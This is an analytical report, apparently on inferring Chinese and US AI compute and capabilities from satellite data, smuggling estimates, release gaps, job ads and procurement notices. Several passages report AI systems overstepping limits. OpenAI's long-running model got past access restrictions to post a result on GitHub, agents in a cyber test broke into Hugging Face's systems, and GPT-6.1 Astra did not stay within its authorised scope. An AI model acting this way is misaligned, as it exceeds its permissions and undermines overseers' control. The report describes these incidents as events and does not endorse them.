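The Chinese energy company Envision is building the Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* reports on an investigation by Al Jazeera's open-source unit, which used satellite images to follow the site from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a huge complex about 15 months later. Data Center Map's *Envision Galaxy Campus* gives April 2025 as the planned start of construction, but the images show that the site was still farmland and a village that July. The listing also gives the total investment as 3 million yuan, with 900 million due to come from the developer's own funds, so at least one of these figures must be in the wrong unit.

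On 6 August 2026, Envision (2026) announced that it had commissioned the campus. The release says the site is designed to scale to more than 2 GW and, "at full build-out", to support up to a million AI chips and a million petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a quadrillion calculations per second). Some news coverage omitted these conditions. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) called the facility "completed" in its headline and gave the design figures underneath. Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* put the planned capacity in its headline, though its text says the first phase was 120 MW.

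SemiAnalysis researchers visited Envision's AI data centre campus in September. *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* (Tom's Hardware) reports that they found Envision had built 120 MW and planned 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, for two unnamed internet companies. Epoch AI recorded the site as operational on 1 November, with 118 MW and 48,000 H100-equivalents.

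| Measure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | about 120 MW | built by September 2026 |
| First two phases | 240 MW | second phase due in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Planned campus, according to SemiAnalysis | 800 MW of IT power | due by the end of 2027 |
| Envision's long-term design | more than 2 GW | no completion date given |

Envision had therefore delivered about 15% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 6% of the long-term design. Envision doesn't give the number format for its target of a million petaFLOPS. If it means 8-bit calculations, the target equals about 500,000 H100s, roughly ten times what Epoch AI thinks is there.

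Lebanon24 instead puts the first phase at nearly 200 MW and says Envision handed it over to customers in late October. If that figure is total facility power, the difference in measurement explains only part of the gap, because Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 1.4 would raise 118 MW to only 165 MW. About 120 MW is more credible because it also fits the 240 MW load that Tom's Hardware gives for the first two phases. But the 120 MW figure may have originally come from Envision, so several outlets repeating it is not strong confirmation.

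The announcement came more than two months before the handover to customers. An observer who took "commissioned" to mean "in use" would have been wrong about the date as well as the size.

### Official totals and independent counts

China publishes national targets and totals for computing power, but they are hard to compare with figures in H100-equivalents because the two may assume different levels of precision. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports an official target of 300 exaFLOPS (300,000 quadrillion calculations per second) for 2025, measured in 32-bit calculations. AI chips are much faster when they use fewer bits to store each number, which makes the numbers less precise. An H100 can perform about 2 quadrillion calculations per second at 8 bits but only about 67 trillion in its ordinary 32-bit mode.

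Dividing China's official target of 300 exaFLOPS by the speed of an H100 does not give a sound estimate of the country's AI capacity. Using the H100's 8-bit speed, which ignores the precision of the target, gives 150,000 H100-equivalents, while using its 32-bit speed gives about 4.5 million. The target covers computing in general, including ordinary servers, whereas Epoch AI counts only chips specialised for AI. Two chips with the same 32-bit speed can also differ widely at 8 bits, so no single conversion factor would work for the whole country.

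Regional totals have the same problem. *Envision Commissions World's Largest AI Data Center Building Using On-Site Renewables*, an unsigned article that is weak evidence on its own, quotes an official count of 273,000 petaFLOPS of "intelligent" computing for the data centres around Hohhot and Ulanqab. That would be about 137,000 H100-equivalents if officials measured at 8-bit precision, and twice as many if they measured at 16-bit.

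ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures computing power in H100-equivalents and warns against simply adding up FLOPS. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, or about 9% of the world total. Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape* had earlier cited an Epoch AI study that put China's share at about 15%. Part of the drop may reflect faster building elsewhere, but a change of method could also explain it, so the two figures aren't reliable evidence of a trend.

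Installed capacity also overstates what China can use. Tom's Hardware describes server farms in remote provinces that sat underused because local demand was low and local governments were reluctant to give up the chips. An official total of installed machines would include them. But Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit, and neither a domestic total nor a satellite survey of China would include that.

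### Estimating smuggled chips

Smugglers don't report their sales, so analysts estimate the number of smuggled chips from cases that have become public. Epoch AI built two models, one starting where chips leave legal supply chains and the other starting with the grey market inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal. Nearly every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

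For the supply side, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. These allege that chips worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for almost 90% of them:

- American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest at least half did. Epoch AI therefore allows a range from $1.25 billion to the full amount.
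- Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The remaining 50,000 may be in China, but a gap in an inventory doesn't show where they went, and the low end of Epoch AI's range for this case is zero.

Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected:

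Total smuggled = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The last term, the share of smuggling that has come to light, matters most and is close to a guess. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 80%, though one of its notes gives 60% as the upper end. Epoch bases the estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that catching one repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. Compared with the total at 25%, the total would be two and a half times as large if the true rate were 10%, and less than a third as large if it were 80%.

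The market model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells, and is adapted from an earlier model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. The assumed ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The middle of those ranges is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the total to nearly 150,000. The number of chips per seller is very poorly known, and the high figure is almost 60 times the low one.

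Epoch AI compares the results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

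The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. Zakaria extended the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's market model uses CNAS's ranges. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates would be wrong.

Epoch AI's combined interval may also be too narrow. The supply-side model alone gives 180,000 to 1.6 million, and the market model gives 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from each, which it acknowledges narrows the range and raises the median. That narrowing is justified only if the two models' errors are independent, but some of the same chips probably appear in both. The interval is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's statement that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, since it leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 294,000.

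Even so, the amounts are too large to ignore, since the median is equivalent to about eight Horingers.

### A weak inference about Beijing Military City

Press reports describe a very large military command complex, nicknamed Beijing Military City, under construction south-west of Beijing. One author has argued that the complex may be cover for an AI programme, but reports no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

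Without that evidence, the site's size and secrecy are only weak evidence of a large AI project. A wartime command complex would be large and secret whether or not it contained AI chips, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An observer who began with a 5% probability that the site hides such a project, and thought its features were 1.2 times as likely if it did, would raise that probability to only about 6%.

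Cooling equipment or a power supply far beyond a command centre's needs would be much more informative, although a military owner might well hide it. The idea remains possible, but there is no basis for including it in estimates of China's computing power.

### Which figures are firm

Outsiders can date construction at a known Chinese site to within a few months, and estimate its power about as well as they can for a site in the United States. They can say with some confidence that none of the Chinese sites they have identified came close to Colossus 2 in late 2026. They know much less about the number and type of chips in a building, particularly if the owner doesn't make its own chips.

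The national total is even less certain. Epoch AI's comparison of alleged smuggling with other supplies implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding the range for smuggling gives a total between about 1.5 and 2.8 million. The real uncertainty is wider, because this range treats the 1.2 million as exact.

Manufacturing limits give a firmer ceiling on how much computing power Huawei can add. Its chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply in China. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

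ChinaTalk argues that the American government can't learn how China uses its computing power without information about the customers, which it could get, for example, by requiring sellers to identify them.

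## What the timing of model releases reveals

A released model shows only the minimum its developer can do, and an unreleased one may already be much better. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it the world's most intelligent model, while the launch's *Safety overview* more carefully calls it the most capable model the company had ever "broadly deployed". Five days later, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) describes that model as internal, unreleased and unnamed, so Astra's test scores could no longer be taken as OpenAI's limit.

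Safeguards make it harder for outsiders to measure what a developer's best model can do. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners. A rival that tested Fable 5 on cyber attacks would mostly have measured the safeguards rather than the underlying model's abilities.

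A public model can look weaker even when the underlying model is stronger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden cyber requests when tested with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, while Astra refused 91.5%. A rival sending the same requests would have got far fewer answers from Astra, although OpenAI rates it as much better at finding and exploiting security flaws.

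A developer's announcement does not reliably indicate the minimum capability of the model it later releases. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, found the final version of OpenAI's o3 model weaker than the preview it had tested earlier.

### How much a release gap hides

An observer can turn the release gap into a rough measure of hidden capability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. Suppose that a company's best internal model improves by 15 points a year on that scale. Then:

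Hidden progress = 15 × release gap in months ÷ 12

A one-month gap hides 1.25 points, and a six-month gap hides 7.5. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before outside partners had access, a gap that hides about 1.7 points.

These figures are averages, but a company's models improve in steps. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, each 7.5 points better than the last, and releases it a month later. For five months out of six, the public has the company's best model. In the remaining month the company is 7.5 points ahead, so its average lead over the six months is 1.25 points. If the company waits six months instead, it is always 7.5 points ahead, because it finishes each new model just as it releases the previous one. In this example, a shorter gap reduces how long outsiders underestimate the company, but while they do, they still underestimate it by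 7.5 points.

The formula also assumes steady progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend in the model's system card (a report on its abilities and risks), so 1.7 points may be too low. But staff began with an early version, which may have been weaker than the one partners received.

The length of the gap depends on which outsiders are counted. A few partners could use Mythos Preview after six weeks, but Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Ordinary customers had to wait until June for Fable 5, a newer model, more than three months after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview widely inside the company.

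### What outsiders learned in 2026

| Date | Model | What outsiders learned | Did the developer choose to tell them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | It was strong at cyber attack, and only a few partners could use it | Yes |
| 20 May | OpenAI's long-running model | It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | Yes |
| 20 July | The same model | It had got round restrictions in internal use, and OpenAI had paused access | Yes, but some of its work was already public against OpenAI's wishes |
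| 1 August | GPT-6 Astra | It was OpenAI's next major model and had produced ten mathematics results | Yes |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities | Yes |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | The first outside organisations could use it | Yes |
| 8 September | Unnamed OpenAI model | It had apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem | Yes |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October | Unclear, because the news came from a newspaper |
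| 6 October | Unnamed OpenAI model | It had produced 722 mathematics manuscripts | Yes |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | It was OpenAI's first released model rated "High" for AI self-improvement | Yes |

Nearly every row in the table is there because a developer decided to publish something, so the table can't show how often companies keep a model entirely secret.

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. During training, the company had already been concerned enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access on 24 February. Its formal safety policy did not require the limits on release, so outsiders relying on the published policy alone would have had no reason to expect them.

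OpenAI (2026) first showed its long-running model through a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Two months later, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) described how the model had got round restrictions on what it could access. OpenAI had paused internal use, added safeguards and then restored limited internal access. By then, outsiders had known of the model for 61 days and still could not use it, so the release gap was at least that long.

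OpenAI was more open about Astra's abilities than about its release date. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* named the model 33 days before its release. The cyber warning followed on 7 August, and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the company's conclusion to the previous night, so rivals learned of it within about a day. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Yet two days before the rollout began, OpenAI declined to say when the model would be broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

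The November rating made GPT-6.2 Astra the first publicly released model to reach the High level on OpenAI's scale for the ability to speed up AI research, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. An internal model could have reached that level earlier, so this is another case where the release date doesn't show when the capability was first achieved.

### What the mathematics results prove

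OpenAI repeatedly used mathematics in 2026 to show what its unreleased models could do. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described an internal model's attempts at ten research problems. These announcements don't reliably predict when a model will be released. Astra followed its August results by 33 days, but the long-running model was still internal after 61 days. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI was working to release the model behind the October manuscripts but gave no date. If that model was GPT-6.2 Astra, it was released 70 days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. If it was a different model, OpenAI may still have had a stronger unreleased model in November.

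A correct proof is good evidence of capability because it is very hard to fake. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematicians interviewed believed that the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct, though they had learned little from it. Many of the October proofs are also available in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them.

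It is much harder to check how the model found a proof. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the October results came from a single AI agent answering one prompt, while the Navier–Stokes work used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing. A rival would draw very different conclusions from those two methods, but couldn't tell from the proofs alone which one OpenAI used. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating the single-agent claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results.

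Rivals also need to know how often the model failed. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI's August announcement did not give the number of unsuccessful attempts. OpenAI put the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000, which Willison took to be the cost of each problem. If it was the total for all ten, each solution cost about $200 on average.

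The October release was more informative. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. If it had been given only 400 problems, the same output would have meant progress on 93% of them and a far more capable model.

Developers also have reason to overstate how original their results are. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that experts found it less novel than it first appeared.

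### What determines a release date

A company may release a finished model quickly to keep up with a rival. When Astra came out, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI had priced the model the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1. Competition may also affect announcements. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof while human mathematicians were closing in on a solution, and Levent Alpöge, who is at Anthropic, was among those working on the problem.

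In November 2026, the three largest American developers all released flagship models within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three Google models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It presents Astra as OpenAI's answer, but OpenAI could hardly have trained and tested a flagship in the eight days after Anthropic's launch. At most, the launch led OpenAI to change the release date of a model that was nearly ready.

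The timing could also be a coincidence. When the two Astra launches are added to OpenAI's public list of its releases, no day between 3 September and 17 November was more than nine days from a release. Counting only the two Astra flagships, which came 75 days apart, is a fairer test. If OpenAI released a flagship every 75 days regardless of what its rivals did, a rival launch would still fall within ten days of one about 27% of the time. The November cluster is therefore modest evidence that companies react to one another.

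Safety tests can delay a capable model, so outsiders may be wrong to read a late release as a sign of weakness. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because the model was dangerously good at cyber attacks. GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed over a different problem. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

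Release timing can also reflect computing capacity, because chips used to answer customers' queries are not available for training. OpenAI first offered Astra to a limited number of organisations. It then released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as intelligent at a fifth of the price, and began offering GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on 7 October. That order would suit a company short of chips, though caution or marketing could explain it equally well. Some releases mainly reduce costs. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task.

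Companies have a marketing reason to talk about a model before they sell it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Its public warning that Astra might be extremely good at hacking also advertised the model to those customers. The warning may still be true, but a rival state should allow for OpenAI's commercial interest in issuing it.

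### Leaks before launch, and bets

Some apparent leaks are planned. OpenAI gave the August warning about Astra to a news outlet first, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) states, and published its own post the same day.

The long-running model leaked a research result during an internal test, in which it found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to share results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for posting on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the contest, so a rival's model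 had used the unreleased model's method before OpenAI described the incident in July. It is unclear whether the participants knew where the method came from.

Gaps in version numbers are a weaker clue. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, then went from GPT-6 Astra straight to GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who had missed the newspaper report might have guessed that OpenAI had held back a 6.1 version of Astra. But a company can skip a number for marketing reasons, so the gap alone would not show that the model existed.

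Employees who know a launch date could also bet on it in a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as a rough probability. Enough of these bets would move the price and reveal the date to anyone watching. But inside knowledge does not always move the price. In July 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder reports that prediction markets had given an AI less than a 20% chance of winning gold by the end of that year, although under slightly stricter criteria. Some OpenAI staff must have known how strong the model was before the announcement, yet the price remained low.

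That market was about a capability. Insiders might be more tempted to bet on a launch date, because they could be surer of winning. Even then, a sudden price movement could come from a false rumour or one confident gambler. An observer would need to know how often such movements had preceded real launches before giving them much weight.

### What training pauses reveal

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Anyone who knows this rule can treat a pause as a possible sign of capability. On 7 August, 27 days before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Rivals learned from this that the model might be at the Critical level.

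The training pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The company attributed the pause to the preliminary evidence about Astra and to a July incident in which OpenAI agents in a cyber test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident. Without OpenAI's explanation, a rival could not have told whether the company had stopped because of a security failure or a much stronger model.

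OpenAI also disclosed in the announcement that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold, and on 1 September it added that it had restarted a large run on 28 August. Rivals could infer that OpenAI was already working on successors to Astra. The next Astra flagship appeared 81 days after the restart, though it may have come from a different run.

Rivals also learned how much computing power the new safeguards used. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covered. That would mean about 20 extra chips for every 100 running a monitored model, which an estimate based on the size of a data centre would miss.

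Inferring a long delay would have been a mistake, because Astra's release began 16 days after the August announcement. The announcement described the two-week pause in the past tense, and other work had continued under stricter controls. Thermal images probably would not have revealed the pause while it was happening.

A developer could announce a pause while continuing to train, and rivals could not easily check. It might do this to encourage competitors to slow down or to make its next model sound formidable. Rivals should give more weight to details that later events, such as a new model or a restarted run, can confirm.

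### What the open-weight lag shows

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Several leading Chinese developers release their models this way, so analysts often compare the best open-weight models with the best closed American ones to see how far behind China is. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model that matches it.

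ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. If that happened on 31 December, China would be just under nine months behind Anthropic's April announcement, but just over ten months behind the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview. At 15 points a year, those lags equal about 11 and 13 points. Release dates show the true gap between two developers only if both keep their models internal for the same length of time before release.

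An open-weight release shows that other states and companies could have a capability by that date at the latest, and the developer cannot take back the copies they have downloaded. Such releases are less useful for estimating the most that Chinese developers can do. ChinaTalk notes that some have begun to keep models closed to make money, and that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced ones. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November, is closed, so a comparison of open-weight models would leave it out. The lag measured by such a comparison could therefore grow because Chinese policy had changed, even if Chinese developers were catching up.

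ChinaTalk's writers also disagreed about whether the Chinese government would keep a Mythos-level model for itself. Four of them put the probability at 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. The writer who gave 45% argued that a model is in many ways easier to hide than a factory.

How much an observer can infer from the lack of a release depends heavily on developers' release policies. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a Chinese developer will have a Mythos-level model by the end of the year. If developers release 90% of such models openly and promptly, seeing no open-weight release would reduce that probability to about 13%. If they release 35%, which is one ChinaTalk writer's probability for a largely unrestricted release, the probability would fall only to about 49%.

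## What hiring, publications and staff reveal

Even a developer that keeps its finished model secret usually has to recruit outsiders to build it. A job listing that hides what the work involves attracts the wrong applicants, so companies disclose details in their listings that they leave out of their announcements.

### Job advertisements

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. OpenAI had 15 vacancies for a consumer device. One involved imaging systems for a battery-powered portable product, another running AI models on the device, and a third mentioned custom chips. Together they suggest a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. Another 21 OpenAI vacancies were in chip development, and nine at DeepMind pointed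 to a humanoid robot.

The advertisements gave fewer clues about the next model. Research jobs made up 12% of vacancies at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Vacancies don't show how many researchers a company already has, so a rival could be wrong to conclude from these figures that both companies were turning away from research. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that one listing might lead to ten hires or none.

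Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, applied the same approach to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. The postings give some evidence of which chips Chinese companies use, which satellite images can't show. ByteDance wanted an engineer to use CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to speed up its main system for running language models, so it was evidently still using Nvidia chips to answer queries. For another vacancy, it favoured applicants who knew Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Wu, Denain and Ho's best guess is that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main training of large models. They found no chip counts and nothing about renting computing power abroad, so the postings do little to narrow the estimates of China's capacity.

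The study partly checks the method against financial reports. Z.ai's sales vacancies mostly involved selling to businesses, while MiniMax's mostly involved marketing. This fits their revenue: Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from running models on customers' own infrastructure, while MiniMax earned about 70% of its revenue from consumer products. Job advertisements can therefore reflect what a company already does, but neither study tested how well they predict what it will do next.

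DeepSeek's vacancies gave outsiders a useful lead. In April 2026 the company advertised jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia where Envision and VNET are building campuses. Until then, Xu had assumed that DeepSeek's data centres were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing (*Why is DeepSeek hiring in Ulanqab?*, 2026). CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) concluded that the company was planning to build a data centre in Ulanqab, but the April advertisements alone could also have meant that it needed staff for a rented building. By August, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*, it was looking for electrical, cooling and civil engineers for large-scale construction, whom a tenant would be less likely to need. An analyst could then search images of one city for a new site, although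 the advertisements gave neither its address nor its size.

### How advertisements mislead

Some job advertisements are for positions that nobody is trying to fill. In *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real*, Bernard describes an advertising agency that told an applicant to check back in two weeks, and then in the summer. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's vacancies, which can help an analyst spot listings that stay up for months.

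Other job adverts are too generic to reveal much. When DeepSeek posted 17 vacancies in March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek's Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) took them as a sign of a shift towards AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. But Wu and colleagues found vacancies for work on coding or coding agents at five of the six companies they studied, so hiring for agents hardly distinguished DeepSeek from its competitors.

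Job titles can also mislead. Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reports that Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The job was about how AI systems should handle information on these subjects, but a keyword search might flag it as weapons work. In Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), a company spokesperson said that titles have to name the exact harm to recruit the right people.

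A lack of job advertisements is weak evidence that a project does not exist. Denain and Hutcheson found no custom-chip vacancies at Anthropic and wrote that the company had no chip project of its own, but The Information has reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip. Anthropic's plans may have changed after March, or the early work may not have required advertising for staff.

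Hiring studies also go out of date. In June, Wu and colleagues found that Chinese developers asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, while American developers asked for 5.5. Among only the postings that stated a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. By September, Liu was reporting in *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* that DeepSeek mainly wanted people with two to ten years' experience.

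### Military procurement notices

Armed forces that want to buy from unfamiliar companies also have to describe what they need. *Summary of “China's Military AI Wish List”*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, covers thousands of public requests for proposals that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2023 and 2024. It describes them as "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities, including space and cyber operations. CSET thinks the PLA probably wanted to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional arms industry. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests the PLA was seeking prototypes rather than large programmes.

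*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. Of the 1,560 organisations that won contracts, 338 won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, so an observer who watched only the state arms companies would have missed most of the repeat suppliers.

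The notices reveal much less about frontier AI. The 2,090 that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The total is about a fifth of the value of the Nvidia chips in the Supermicro smuggling case. These contracts show how the PLA wants to use AI, but they are far too small to be a frontier developer's main spending.

A large secret programme could still exist outside this sample. McFaul and colleagues had only public documents, and they note that a company that wins a public contract may later get access to invitation-only ones. Some notices from early 2023 were also missing. If we compare May to December of each year, the number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20%, although the study gives 16%.

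Researchers define AI differently, so counts from different studies don't show a trend. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024) found 1,617 procurement announcements since 2020 with the keywords "smart" and "intelligence", words that can also describe fairly ordinary automation. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020.

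These studies of vacancies and procurement notices all examined organisations that were advertising openly. They can't show how often such methods would find a covert project, which is the most important case, because a covert project could recruit privately.

### Why ideas leak more easily than models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up about a terabyte, and the developer can keep that file on guarded servers and watch for large transfers. The methods used to train the model are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls these methods algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The same insight may exist in code, documents and several researchers' memories.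 Some take only a few sentences to explain, and participants in the study's workshop said even a major one could leak through an overheard phone call.

The study lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain an insight, most of them from an earlier RAND study of model weights. Five of the six new ones involve people or surveillance. They include learning from former employees, looking over someone's shoulder, and elicitation, which means steering an apparently innocent conversation towards secrets. Conferences are good places for elicitation because researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret. The experts rated former employees as a feasible source even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000.

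These ratings come from 20 specialists, ten of whom attended a workshop in May 2025 while the others took part remotely. The study supports the claim that conversation and job changes are serious risks, but it doesn't measure how often insights leak or support any estimate of how much rivals have learned this way.

A rival can run stolen weights immediately, whereas it needs chips, data and engineers to apply a leaked insight. But it can then use the insight in several generations of models. Knowing a developer's methods would also help an observer estimate what the developer can do with a data centre of known size.

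### Limits on travel

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels and include travel restrictions only in the top two, which are designed to stop leading intelligence agencies. China has reportedly begun to use such restrictions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported the following month that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely.

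The reports suggest that Beijing considers these people's knowledge valuable, but are weak evidence of a hidden breakthrough. According to the *Journal*, the authorities also feared that the United States might detain travellers and use them as bargaining chips, a risk that would exist even if the travellers knew no secrets. Whatever the motive, the travel limits make informal conversations with foreign researchers rarer, so outsiders lose a source of information.

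### Staff moves, departures and open letters

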